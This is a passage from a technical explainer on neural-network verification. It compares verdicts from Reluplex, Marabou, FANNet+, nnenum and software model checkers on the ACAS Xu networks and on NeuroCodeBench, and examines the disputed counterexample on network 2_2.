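5. If there is a violation, stop and return SAT. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next combination of segments.
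6. When no combinations remain, leave a different input free and start again from step 3.

The method can also leave several inputs free at once. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The grid example has only one input, so there are no others to hold fixed, and a checker that works with real numbers would find 1/3. The method can fail on two copies of the small network placed side by side. Their inputs, x and y, are both between 0 and 1, and each output equals its input. The property is that the two outputs never both lie between 0.33 and 0.34, so the violations fill a square with sides of 0.01.

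Suppose the method divides each range into two halves. It first leaves x free and fixes y at one random value from each half. This finds the violation only if the value from the lower half lies between 0.33 and 0.34, which has a probability of 0.01/0.5, or 2%. It then leaves y free and fixes x in the same way, for another 2% chance. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. In the other 96% of runs, the method returns NF for a property that is false.

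Ten segments for each input would raise the chance of success to 19%. More segments make a miss less likely, but NF is still not a proof, because each check covers one line through the square and no finite number of lines can cover every point in it.

The same is true of the five-dimensional ACAS Xu regions. For properties 1 and 2, Naseer and colleagues divided the distance into three segments, each angle into four and each speed into two. Varying one input at a time gives 64 + 48 + 48 + 96 + 96 = 352 lines through the region, and FANNet+ does not examine the points between them.

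The verdict is SAT if any line has a violation, and timeout if none does but at least one check runs out of time. NF means that every check finished without finding a violation. The time limit for ACAS Xu was two hours.

### What "sound but incomplete" means here

Naseer and colleagues call random input segmentation sound but incomplete. They argue that it is sound because every input they examine belongs to the original region, so a violation among those inputs also violates the original property. In her doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) notes that the method is incomplete because the requirement may still fail for an input it leaves out.

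Researchers also call many relaxation-based verifiers "sound but incomplete", and here the phrase means nearly the opposite. Relaxed bounds such as DeepPoly's can prove that a property holds, but a violation they appear to allow may not be real.

| Method | If it finds a violation | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Complete search, such as Reluplex in exact arithmetic | the property fails | the property holds |
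| Relaxed bounds alone | the property may still hold | the property holds |
| Random input segmentation | the property fails | undecided |

Naseer and colleagues point out this difference and stress that their method gives no false alarms. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a verifier is unsound only if it wrongly returns "holds". Random input segmentation is sound under that definition because it never returns "holds".

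The soundness argument depends on the program drawing every value from the allowed region and calculating the network's output correctly. If the program fails to do either, a SAT verdict can be wrong, so the counterexample is still worth checking.

### The SMT solver inside the model checker

Some model checkers store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which represent logical formulas compactly but can need a lot of memory. Others, such as nuXmv, pass the search to a SAT or SMT solver. According to *FANNet*, nuXmv supports both real numbers and unbounded integers.

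For a feed-forward network, an SMT-based model checker ends up with a query much like those in the earlier sections. This is because it uses bounded model checking, which examines only paths up to a fixed length. The method is normally incomplete, since a longer path may contain a violation. But in these models, every output state is one step from the initial state. Naseer therefore concludes that if no two-state path contains a violation, neither does any longer path.

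The checker can therefore express the whole search as one formula. The first state must be an allowed input, the second must follow from it through the network, and the requirement must fail in the second state. For the property about outputs between 0.33 and 0.34, the formula consists of these constraints:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ 1
h1 = if x ≥ 0 then x else 0
h2 = if −x ≥ 0 then −x else 0
y = h1 + h2
0.33 ≤ y ≤ 0.34
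```

This is the if-then-else encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to general-purpose SMT solvers. Naseer and colleagues' algorithm for FANNet+ handles a ReLU the same way, with an if-statement that replaces a negative sum with 0. States and temporal operators don't make the problem harder here, because the system takes only one step.

SMT solving and model checking are therefore not fully independent methods. If nuXmv and Reluplex agree on a network, that is useful evidence against a programming error in either one, because the two programs were written separately and handle ReLUs differently. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated kinds of search, because both programs look for a solution to nearly the same constraints.

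The two methods can also be combined. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) considered bounded model checking of neural-network controllers with Reluplex as the solver. A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and chooses an action that changes it. Here the transitions represent real steps in time, and the bound is the number of steps the checker looks ahead. Model checking can therefore find actions that are harmless at first but lead to an unsafe state several steps later, which a single query about the network would miss.

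Published descriptions of the engine used in FANNet and FANNet+ vary. *FANNet* describes the first version as SMT-based, but the 2023 paper calls that version both SAT-based and explicit-state, a term for checkers that list states one by one. The thesis describes both versions as SMT-based bounded model checking. These labels are compatible if "explicit-state" refers to how FANNet listed the noise values and "SMT-based" refers to the solver that nuXmv used. The FANNet+ repository also specifies SMT-based model checking and lists nuXmv 1.1.1 as the tested version.

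The 2023 paper does not specify whether the symbolic inputs of FANNet+ are real numbers, integers or fractions with a fixed step. FANNet used whole percentages for its noise, but the ACAS Xu inputs can hardly all be integers, because the bearing in properties 3 and 4 runs from −0.06 to 0.06 radians, and the only integer in that range is 0. If the free input is a real number, each check in random input segmentation covers a complete line. Otherwise, each check covers only separate points on that line, which makes an NF verdict even weaker.

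## Did Reluplex, Marabou and a model checker agree on the ACAS Xu networks?

Reluplex and Marabou never contradicted each other on these networks, but the model checker FANNet+ contradicted them once. Naseer and colleagues found this by running all three tools on properties 1 to 4 of all 45 networks, or 180 instances. On property 4 of network 2_2, FANNet+ returned SAT and the other two returned UNSAT. The published counterexample lies outside the region that the property allows, so it does not show which verdict is correct. The verdicts also differ from older ones in two cases on property 2.

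Each tool had two hours per instance. FANNet+ ran under CentOS 7 on an Intel Core i9-9900X processor, while Reluplex and Marabou ran under Ubuntu 18.04 in a virtual machine. The aim was to compare verdicts rather than speed, but the different setups can still affect which instances time out. Naseer and colleagues cite the 2019 Marabou paper but do not give the version, search procedure or number of processors, so it is unclear how much Marabou's search differed from Reluplex's.

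### All 180 verdicts

The appendix to the study lists the verdicts network by network. The table below groups the networks that have the same three verdicts.

| Property | Networks | Number | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1_1, 1_2, 1_4 to 1_9, 2_1, 2_4, 3_1 to 3_5, 4_3, 4_4, 5_1, 5_3, 5_4 | 20 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Timeout |
| 1 | 1_3, 2_2, 2_3, 4_2, 4_6, 4_7, 5_2, 5_5 | 8 | Timeout | UNSAT | Timeout |
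| 1 | 3_7 | 1 | UNSAT | Timeout | Timeout |
| 1 | 2_5 to 2_9, 3_6, 3_8, 3_9, 4_1, 4_5, 4_8, 4_9, 5_6 to 5_9 | 16 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 | 1_2, 2_1 to 2_8, 3_1, 3_4 to 3_9, 4_3 to 4_9, 5_1, 5_2, 5_4 to 5_9 | 31 | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 2 | 1_4, 2_9, 4_1 | 3 | SAT | Timeout | SAT |
| 2 | 1_5, 1_6, 5_3 | 3 | SAT | SAT | Timeout |
| 2 | 1_3, 1_7, 3_2 | 3 | SAT | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 | 1_1 | 1 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Timeout |
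| 2 | 1_9 | 1 | UNSAT | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 | 1_8, 3_3, 4_2 | 3 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 3 | 1_7, 1_8, 1_9 | 3 | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 3 | 2_8, 5_2 | 2 | UNSAT | UNSAT | NF |
| 3 | the other 40 | 40 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Timeout |
| 4 | 1_7, 1_8, 1_9 | 3 | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 4 | 2_2 | 1 | UNSAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| 4 | 1_2, 1_3, 1_6, 2_1, 2_5 to 2_8, 3_5, 4_8 | 10 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Timeout |
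| 4 | the other 31 | 31 | UNSAT | UNSAT | NF |

The totals for each tool are:

| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | NF | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 46 | 107 | – | 27 |
| Marabou | 40 | 113 | – | 27 |
| FANNet+ | 41 | – | 33 | 106 |

Reluplex and Marabou each decided 153 instances, but the two sets differed. Marabou proved property 1 on 28 networks and Reluplex on 21, while Reluplex found 40 violations of property 2 and Marabou found 34.

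### Where the verdicts overlap

Two tools can agree or conflict only on an instance that both of them decide.

| Pair | Decided by both | Both SAT | Both UNSAT | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex and Marabou | 145 | 40 | 105 | 0 |
| Reluplex and FANNet+ | 41 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou and FANNet+ | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |

The 105 UNSAT verdicts that both programs returned are the most useful part of this table, because an UNSAT verdict is hard to check on its own. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the programs were less closely related, because a flaw in the Reluplex procedure could have caused the same errors in both.

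FANNet+ cannot return UNSAT, so it adds no evidence for those 105 verdicts. All 40 of its matches with Reluplex are violations. Of these, 34 concern property 2, and the other six concern properties 3 and 4 on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, which Katz and colleagues never intended those properties to cover.

All 33 NF results fall on instances where both solvers returned UNSAT. They are compatible with those verdicts but add little support, because FANNet+ checks only a set of lines through the region. Property 4 accounts for 31 of the results and property 3 for two. One likely reason is that property 3 needs more checks, and a single timeout prevents an NF. With the segment counts that Naseer and colleagues list in the extended version of their paper, varying one input at a time takes 352 checks for property 3 and 128 for property 4, where the intruder's heading is fixed.

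According to the study's main text, FANNet+ found every violation the solvers found "unless the verification times out", which is correct. According to the appendix, it found them all within the time limit, but the appendix's own tables contradict this. On property 2, Reluplex returned SAT for networks 1_3, 1_5, 1_6, 1_7, 3_2 and 5_3, and FANNet+ timed out on all six. Marabou also returned SAT for three of them.

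### A fourth tool on the same instances

An earlier paper, *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak et al., 2020), covers the same 180 instances with a different kind of search. Its tool, nnenum, carries the whole input region through the network as a geometric set. If a ReLU is active for every point in the set, or inactive for every point, nnenum keeps the set whole. Otherwise it splits the set where the ReLU's input is zero and follows both pieces. Each piece that reaches the output has a fixed state for every ReLU, so the network is linear on it and nnenum can check it for violations with linear programming. If no piece contains a violation, the property holds.

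This is feasible for a network with 300 ReLUs because most combinations of ReLU states never occur within the input region. For property 2 on network 4_2, one of the harder instances, nnenum followed 484,555 paths. Using 12 processor threads on a laptop, it decided each of the 180 instances within 10 minutes. In the terms used here, it returned SAT on 45 and UNSAT on 135.

These results make it possible to check the verdicts from the 2023 study, including those that only one tool reached.

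| Tool in the 2023 study | SAT or UNSAT verdicts | Same as nnenum | Different from nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 153 | 152 | property 2 on 1_7 |
| Marabou | 153 | 153 | none |
| FANNet+ | 41 | 40 | property 4 on 2_2 |

The match between nnenum and Marabou is better evidence than the match between Marabou and Reluplex, because nnenum works differently, but it is still not a proof. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors, because they had no linear programming solver that was both fast and safe against them. They also used the GLPK library, which supplied Reluplex's simplex engine, so a fault in GLPK could affect both nnenum and Reluplex, whereas Marabou has its own engine.

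The paper also compares nnenum with Marabou and two other verifiers, NNV and Neurify. NNV uses an older version of the same geometric method. Neurify computes rough bounds on the outputs and splits the input region wherever the bounds are too loose. The four tools gave consistent verdicts, which Bak and colleagues call "a good sanity check for implementation correctness".

Their timings also suggest that FANNet+ tended to confirm the violations that were easier to find. nnenum found violations of property 2 on 39 networks and took longer than 8 seconds on only three of them (1_3, 1_6 and 5_3). FANNet+ timed out on all three, probably because the violations there fill a small part of the input region and are hard to hit with randomly placed lines. The other two violations FANNet+ missed, on 1_5 and 3_2, took nnenum about a second each, but Neurify failed to find either within 10 minutes.

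### The conflict on network 2_2

Property 4 forbids a clear-of-conflict (COC) advisory when a slower intruder is close and almost straight ahead. Naseer and colleagues give [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720] as the counterexample that FANNet+ found for network 2_2.

| Input | Printed value | Allowed by property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, in feet | 1600 | 1500 to 1800 |
| Bearing to the intruder, in radians | 3 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
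| Intruder's relative heading, in radians | 0 | 0 |
| Ownship's speed, in feet per second | 1100 | at least 1000 |
| Intruder's speed, in feet per second | 720 | 700 to 800 |

Four of the five values are in range, but the bearing is outside its limits of −0.06 and 0.06. The extended version of the same paper gives the same limits, so a different definition of the property does not explain the difference.

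A bearing of 3 radians is about 172 degrees, which puts the intruder almost directly behind the ownship. Because the ownship is 380 feet per second faster, the two aircraft are moving apart. COC would be sensible advice, and a network that gave it would not violate property 4.

The printed value may not be the one that FANNet+ used, however. It has at least three possible readings.

| Meaning of "3" | Bearing in radians | Inside the region? |
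|---|---|---|
| 3 radians | 3 | no |
| 3 degrees | 0.052 | yes |
| 3 hundredths of a radian | 0.03 | yes |

The last reading is plausible because every printed value is a whole number. If the model's inputs were whole numbers, the bearing would have needed a smaller unit than radians. Hundredths of a radian would give the bearing a range from −6 to 6. Degrees also fit, as 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees. A misprint for 0.03 would have the same effect as the third reading.

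Under either of these readings, the conflict would be real, because a point inside the region would violate the property and the five tools that returned UNSAT would all be wrong. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex returned UNSAT for property 4 on all 42 intended networks in 2017, which covers this instance. The 2023 reruns of Reluplex and Marabou gave the same verdict. In the comparison by Bak and colleagues, nnenum and Neurify each took about 2 seconds to reach it, NNV took 14 and Marabou took 520. These tools share some methods and perhaps some code, but it would be surprising if they all missed the same violation.

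Alternatively, the model of network 2_2 may have had the wrong bearing limits, so that FANNet+ searched outside the region. The mistake would probably have to be specific to this network. If the models for all 45 networks had allowed an intruder behind the ownship, FANNet+ should have found violations of property 4 on many of them, because COC is usually reasonable advice there. It found violations on only four, including the three where the other tools also found them.

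Input scaling could also be at fault. FANNet+ normalises each input by subtracting one constant and dividing by another. The ACAS Xu networks exist in versions that expect different constants. An example by MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, rescales both the weights and the inputs before it applies settings designed for the competition's version. If a tool combines one version's weights with another's constants, it evaluates the network at the wrong point. But that mistake would normally affect all the networks, and FANNet+ matched Reluplex on its other 40 violations.

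It is also unclear why the numbers are so round. Random input segmentation fixes most inputs at random values, which would rarely be as round as 1600, 1100 and 720. Either the model allowed only certain values, or someone rounded the numbers for print. If they were rounded, the printed point might not reproduce the violation even with the right unit for the bearing.

Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed the counterexample with Maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface. They do not describe the check, and what it establishes depends on how they did it:

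- If they ran the network at a bearing of 3 radians and looked only at the outputs, they would probably have found that COC had the lowest score. This would confirm the output half of the counterexample but not the input half. It would also be compatible with Marabou's UNSAT, which covers only bearings between −0.06 and 0.06.
- If they ran the network at a point inside the region and COC had the lowest score, the counterexample is valid. Marabou's own UNSAT verdict would then be wrong, which would be a serious bug and worth reporting in its own right.
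- If they gave Marabou the printed point together with the original input limits, it should have returned UNSAT, because a bearing of 3 breaks those limits.

The first case requires the fewest errors, since all the solvers' verdicts could then be correct, but it does not explain why FANNet+ tried that bearing. The published evidence does not support a figure caption in the paper that says FANNet+ gave the correct result where the tools differed. The evidence for UNSAT is much stronger, and the SAT verdict remains unconfirmed.

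Running the network at bearings of 0.03, 0.052 and 3 radians, with the other four inputs as printed, would resolve most of the uncertainty. If COC has the lowest score only at 3 radians, the printed point is not a counterexample, and the conflict probably comes from a mistake in the FANNet+ run. If COC has the lowest score at either of the smaller bearings, there is a problem with the five solvers' results.

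Readers can also look into the conflict in the FANNet+ repository and the VNN-COMP results. The repository, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, includes sample results and the scripts for random input segmentation. Its instructions do not mention the conflict or give a unit for the bearing, so readers would need to check the model files to see how the tool represents the bearing. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, also covers this instance. It publishes its result files, and in 2022 its organisers asked readers to help audit them.

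### Does property 2 fail on 35 networks or 34?

The 2017 and 2023 runs of Reluplex give different counts for property 2 on the 36 networks for which Katz and colleagues intended it.

| Source of the verdicts | SAT | UNSAT | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Reluplex, 2023 rerun | 34 | 0 | 2 (3_3 and 4_2) |
| nnenum, 2020 | 34 | 2 (3_3 and 4_2) | 0 |

The rerun alone is compatible with the 2017 result, because one of the two networks that timed out could satisfy the property and the other violate it. But nnenum returned UNSAT for both, so at least one of the 36 networks must have had a different verdict in 2017 than in 2020. Katz and colleagues give only totals for this property, so their paper does not show which.

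If nnenum is right, one of the 35 violations reported in 2017 was not a violation. However, only nnenum supports this result. Marabou, NNV and Neurify all failed to decide either network within 10 minutes. Bak and colleagues also report that in an earlier evaluation of network 4_2, every tool either ran for more than 55 minutes without an answer or ran out of memory.

The two programs may also have searched different regions. Like property 1, property 2 sets no maximum distance, so each tool has to supply one. If the 2017 query allowed greater distances than nnenum's, it could have included a violation outside the region nnenum searched. A rounding error or a mistake in the count could also explain the difference.

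The time the 2017 paper gives for its single UNSAT verdict is also probably an error. The paper reports 463 seconds and 88,388 case splits, which is about 190 splits per second, but in every other row of the same table Reluplex made between 1.8 and 4.5 splits per second. At those rates, 88,388 splits would take about 5 to 13 hours. A true time of several hours would also explain why the rerun timed out after two hours on both of the networks that nnenum found to satisfy the property.

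The second discrepancy concerns network 1_7, which is outside the 36. In the rerun, Reluplex returned SAT for property 2 on this network, but according to Bak and colleagues, nnenum returned UNSAT after 17 seconds and Neurify after 6. Naseer and colleagues could not have spotted this conflict from their own results, because Marabou and FANNet+ both timed out there. Because they print no counterexample, it is unclear whether Reluplex found a real violation, made a rounding error or searched a slightly different region, or whether the table contains a copying error. If the property holds on 1_7, FANNet+ missed five violations of property 2 rather than six.

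All three disputed results are SAT verdicts: FANNet+ on 2_2, Reluplex on 1_7 and the extra violation from 2017. A SAT verdict should be easy to check, but the papers give no counterexample for two of these, and the one they give for the third violates the property's limits.

### Why did Reluplex prove property 1 on fewer networks?

Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 networks in 2017 but on only 21 in the rerun. It timed out on every network where it no longer found a proof, and no verdict changed from UNSAT to SAT.

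The time limit probably explains much of the drop. The 2017 proofs took about 2.7 hours each on average, longer than the rerun's two-hour limit. The virtual machine may also have slowed Reluplex. Naseer and colleagues do not list running times for Reluplex, so the two effects cannot be separated.

In 2017, Reluplex took an average of about 11 minutes per network for property 3 and 5 minutes for property 4, both far below two hours. The rerun reproduced all 84 UNSAT verdicts for these two properties.

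Results from later tools show how much timeouts on property 1 depend on the method. The table gives the number of networks on which each tool proved the property. The 10-minute results come from Bak and colleagues, who let Marabou and nnenum use 12 parallel workers or threads.

| Tool | Time limit per network | Networks proved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | more than 2.7 hours | 41 |
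| Reluplex, 2023 rerun | 2 hours | 21 |
| Marabou, 2023 | 2 hours | 28 |
| Marabou, 2020 | 10 minutes | 15 |
| NNV, 2020 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| nnenum, 2020 | 10 minutes | 45 |
| Neurify, 2020 | 10 minutes | 45 |

Neurify needed at most 47 seconds for any of these networks, and less than a second for many. Bak and colleagues explain that the property is easy for a tool that starts with rough bounds, because the real scores are far below the limit. On network 1_1, for example, the COC score always stays below 1, so even a very loose upper bound is enough to show that it cannot reach the limit of 1500. A tool that has to follow every path through the network does not benefit from this margin. They also find the property strange, because the system chooses an advisory by comparing the scores, so their absolute size has no effect.

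All 130 UNSAT verdicts from 2017, for which the original paper had no outside check, are compatible with nnenum's later results. Nnenum and Neurify both found that property 1 holds on all 45 networks, so the 41 proofs from 2017 agree with theirs whichever networks they covered. The verdicts for properties 3 and 4 also match. For properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, which each concern one network, nnenum, Neurify, NNV and Marabou all returned UNSAT, as Reluplex had. The remaining UNSAT verdict, for property 2, is compatible if it concerned network 3_3 or 4_2.

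For property 8, nnenum found a violation in less than a second, while Reluplex took about 11 hours. Property 7 covers the network's entire input space, and Reluplex timed out on it in 2017. Neurify found a violation in 804 seconds, and nnenum also found one after about 100 minutes and hundreds of millions of paths, so the property fails on network 1_9.

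## Do model checkers for software give the same verdicts?

In a 2021 study on the ACAS Xu networks, the C model checker ESBMC agreed with Marabou on all 32 networks that both decided, but every verdict was UNSAT and concerned the same easy property. On a later benchmark with known answers, eight software verifiers, including ESBMC, returned a decisive verdict in only 14% of runs, and more than a fifth of those verdicts were wrong.

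### A network as a C program

Marabou and nuXmv-based tools such as FANNet+ work from a description of the network, while a software verifier reads the code that a device would run, including how that code rounds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses two converters, onnx2c and keras2c, to turn a trained network into plain C with the weights as constants.

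The user then adds a main function that states the allowed inputs and the property. For the small network from earlier sections, with an input from −1 to 1 and the property that the output stays below 1.2, the program could look like this:

```
int main() {
  float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x >= -1.0f && x <= 1.0f);
  float h1 = fmaxf(x, 0.0f);
  float h2 = fmaxf(-x, 0.0f);
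  float y = h1 + h2;
  if (y >= 1.2f) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The first line of the function lets x be any floating-point number, and the `assume` line discards every run in which x is outside the region. The property fails if any remaining run reaches `reach_error`. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, uses this format. The 2021 study instead ends the program with an `assert` statement, which has the same effect. Software verifiers report a program as safe, which corresponds to UNSAT here, or unsafe, which corresponds to SAT.

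### From program to formula

ESBMC and CBMC are bounded model checkers. They treat the program's input as an unknown and unroll each loop up to a fixed number of iterations. As with nuXmv, the bound need not exclude any of the program's behavior here, because each loop in the code for a feed-forward network runs a known number of times.

The checker gives a variable a new name each time the program changes it, which turns every assignment into an equation. For example, a ReLU becomes a₂ = (if a₁ < 0 then 0 else a₁). The checker combines these equations with the assumptions and the negated property, then runs a solver to look for a solution. Apart from the arithmetic, this is the if-then-else encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to general SMT solvers.

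Marabou treats a weighted sum as one linear equation over real numbers. A C program calculates the sum one operation at a time and may round after each, so a correct verdict on the code can differ from a correct verdict on the real-valued network. To capture the rounding, the model checker's formula represents each number as bits and describes how every operation sets the bits of its result.

The bits can follow the floating-point standard or a fixed-point format, which is common on small devices. In the fixed-point format ⟨k, l⟩, k bits hold the sign and the whole part and l bits hold the fraction, so every number is a multiple of 1/2ˡ. In ⟨5, 3⟩, for example, 3.25 is 00011 followed by 010, or three and two eighths.

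Formulas of this kind grow quickly. In the 2021 study, ESBMC could not check any of the test properties within 128 gigabytes of memory unless it simplified the expressions first. Among the solvers, Yices was sometimes a hundred times faster than Boolector, and Z3 failed to finish most of the runs.

Some software verifiers follow a program's paths separately instead of building one large formula. In a ReLU network, each path is one combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so 19 ReLUs give 524,288 paths. Böing, Howar and colleagues reduce this number in *Neural Network Verification with DSE* by discarding impossible combinations after each layer. On a network with 38 ReLUs, their program took 15 hours to list the possible paths and about 5 minutes to check a property on them. MathSAT solved the same task as a single formula in 43 minutes, while Z3 needed more than five days. Listing the paths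 saves time only if the user has many properties to check on the same network.

### ESBMC, Marabou and Neurify on property 1

The 2021 study *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* ran its ESBMC-based method, Marabou and Neurify on property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The study used this property, which limits the COC score, because it caused the fewest timeouts. The main aim was to compare speed, but the paper also lists every verdict.

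| Tool | Numbers in the query | UNSAT | SAT | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC-based method | fixed-point, format ⟨28, 4⟩ | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurify | real | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou | real | 32 | 0 | 13 |

The paper plots the running times but does not list them. ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou and took almost the same time on every network. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when it used up to 22 processors, but slower on 24 of the 45 when it used a single thread.

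The verdicts do not conflict, and they match the UNSAT verdicts that nnenum returned for all 45 networks in 2020. Marabou's 32 proofs cover six networks on which it timed out in the 2023 study by Naseer and colleagues. In that study, Marabou also proved the property on two networks that are not among the 32, which brings its total across the two studies to 34.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the tools examined different networks. With four bits for the fraction, every weight is a multiple of 1/16, so a weight of 0.03 must become 0 or 0.0625. The verdict could stay the same despite such coarse rounding because, as noted earlier, the real scores are far below the property's limit.

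The method also uses Frama-C, a separate analysis tool for C code, to calculate an interval for each variable, and adds these intervals to the program as assumptions. With such a wide margin, the intervals may be enough to prove property 1 on their own, which would explain why ESBMC took about the same time on every network. But if an interval were too narrow, the assumption would exclude real behaviour of the network, and ESBMC could return UNSAT when a violation exists.

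Finally, a faulty tool that returned UNSAT for every query would have produced the same 45 verdicts. A better test needs properties that fail as well as properties that hold, and correct answers from a source other than the tools.

### 912 programs with known answers

Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) published 607 programs for such a test in *NeuroCodeBench*. They argued that earlier work, including the 2021 study, was an unreliable source of answers because it relied on a single tool's verdicts. Manino and Lucas Cordeiro worked on both papers, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

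NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which Manino and colleagues first posted in October 2025, has 912 programs. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462.

| Category | Holds | Fails | How the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | trial of every 32-bit input |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | trial of every 32-bit input |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction and two test runs |
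| Logical-formula networks | 48 | 48 | construction |
| Polynomial networks | 48 | 48 | trial of every 32-bit input |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction and random inputs |
| Probability density (VNN-COMP) | 22 | 13 | competition verdicts, with counterexamples rerun |
| Reinforcement learning (VNN-COMP) | 103 | 193 | competition verdicts, with counterexamples rerun |

The polynomial networks have only one input, so a computer can run them on every floating-point number in the allowed range. The other networks have too many inputs for that.

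A Hopfield network repairs a pattern in which some signs have flipped. In these examples, raising an input never lowers an output, so two runs, one with the lowest allowed inputs and one with the highest, are enough to establish the limits of the outputs.

The structure of a Lipschitz-bounded network limits how fast its output can change. Here the output never changes by more than the input does, so one run at the centre of the region gives a guaranteed output range for every other input in it. For properties that fail, Manino and colleagues ran 10 million random inputs and based the limits on the highest output they found.

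The logical-formula networks use the construction from Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness proof. Manino and colleagues also noticed the error in the proof's test for inputs of 0 or 1, described earlier, and replaced the test with x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1 for inputs in that range. They produced formulas with a solution by choosing the solution first and adding random clauses that it satisfies. They produced formulas without a solution by starting from "A and not A" and repeatedly replacing a clause C with the pair "C or B" and "C or not B", which preserves the contradiction.

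The answers are least certain in the two categories from VNN-COMP. The tools in that competition treat networks as functions on real numbers, so their verdicts may not apply to the C code. Manino and colleagues ran each counterexample through the C code and removed 2 of 208 programs because the violation did not occur. They had no such check for the 125 programs in which the property is supposed to hold, so those answers depend on the competition's tools.

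Known answers can also contain mistakes. Manino and colleagues list ten faulty programs in the first version, including two with wrong inequality signs and one with the wrong expected verdict. The answers for maths functions assume that the C library rounds every result correctly, which the 1999 C standard does not require.

### How eight tools did

Manino and colleagues ran the SV-COMP 2024 versions of eight tools. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The first three tools in the table are mainly model checkers. This division is rough because many software verifiers combine several methods, and some of the other five also use model checking.

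| Tool | Correct | Wrong SAT | Wrong UNSAT | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |

On average, the tools returned correct verdicts for 11% of the programs and incorrect ones for 3%. Most runs ended without a verdict. Of the 1,018 verdicts returned, 225 (22%) were wrong, and 215 of those reported a violation that does not exist.

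ESBMC has the best record among the tools that made no errors. Everyone who created the benchmark also works on ESBMC, although they say they did not change it for this test.

The next table shows the number of correct verdicts in each category, with the number of wrong ones in brackets.

| Category (programs) | CBMC | ESBMC | DIVINE | Pinaka | PeSCo | CPAchecker | UAutomizer | 2LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
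| Single layers (86) | 69 (7) | 72 | 5 | 59 (13) | 36 | 27 | 23 (8) | 0 |
| Activation functions (57) | 23 (33) | 27 | 4 | 19 (36) | 11 | 10 | 8 (4) | 12 |
| Maths functions (58) | 22 (33) | 25 | 0 | 22 (33) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Lipschitz-bounded (108) | 55 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical-formula (96) | 41 (24) | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial (96) | 45 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
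| Hopfield (80) | 36 (24) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **VNN-COMP:** reinforcement learning (296) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **VNN-COMP:** probability density (35) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The VNN-COMP categories matter most for a comparison with Marabou because they come from the kind of task Marabou was built for. CBMC decided 80 of these 331 programs, all correctly, and the other seven tools returned no verdicts.

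These networks have 64 to 512 hidden nodes, which is similar to an ACAS Xu network's 300. ESBMC could not decide any of these networks, though it quickly completed 45 proofs in 2021. This supports the explanation that the earlier results were due in large part to low-precision numbers, Frama-C's intervals and an easy property.

ESBMC's results on the other networks also show that it reaches its limits at small network sizes. Of the 16 Lipschitz-bounded programs it solved, 10 used the smallest networks, with layers only four nodes wide. On wider networks, it found some violations but never proved that a property held.

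### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Many of the errors involve maths functions such as tanh, whose code is not part of the program. CBMC often assumes such a function can return any number, or any number within a broad range. It may then report a violation that depends on a value the real function would never return.

Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding C code for the functions, taken from MUSL, an open-source library. CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25, and Pinaka's fell from 82 to 5. But PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45, CPAchecker's from 0 to 17 and ESBMC's from 0 to 3.

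Missing functions do not explain all the wrong verdicts, because CBMC also returned 24 wrong SAT verdicts on the logical-formula networks, which use only ReLUs. Manino and colleagues ran CBMC's counterexamples on those networks and found that the outputs did not violate the property, but they do not identify the cause of the errors.

Across all the tools, nearly all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds of a run. The correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds, so a very quick verdict from one of these tools deserves extra suspicion.

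### What changed after the first version

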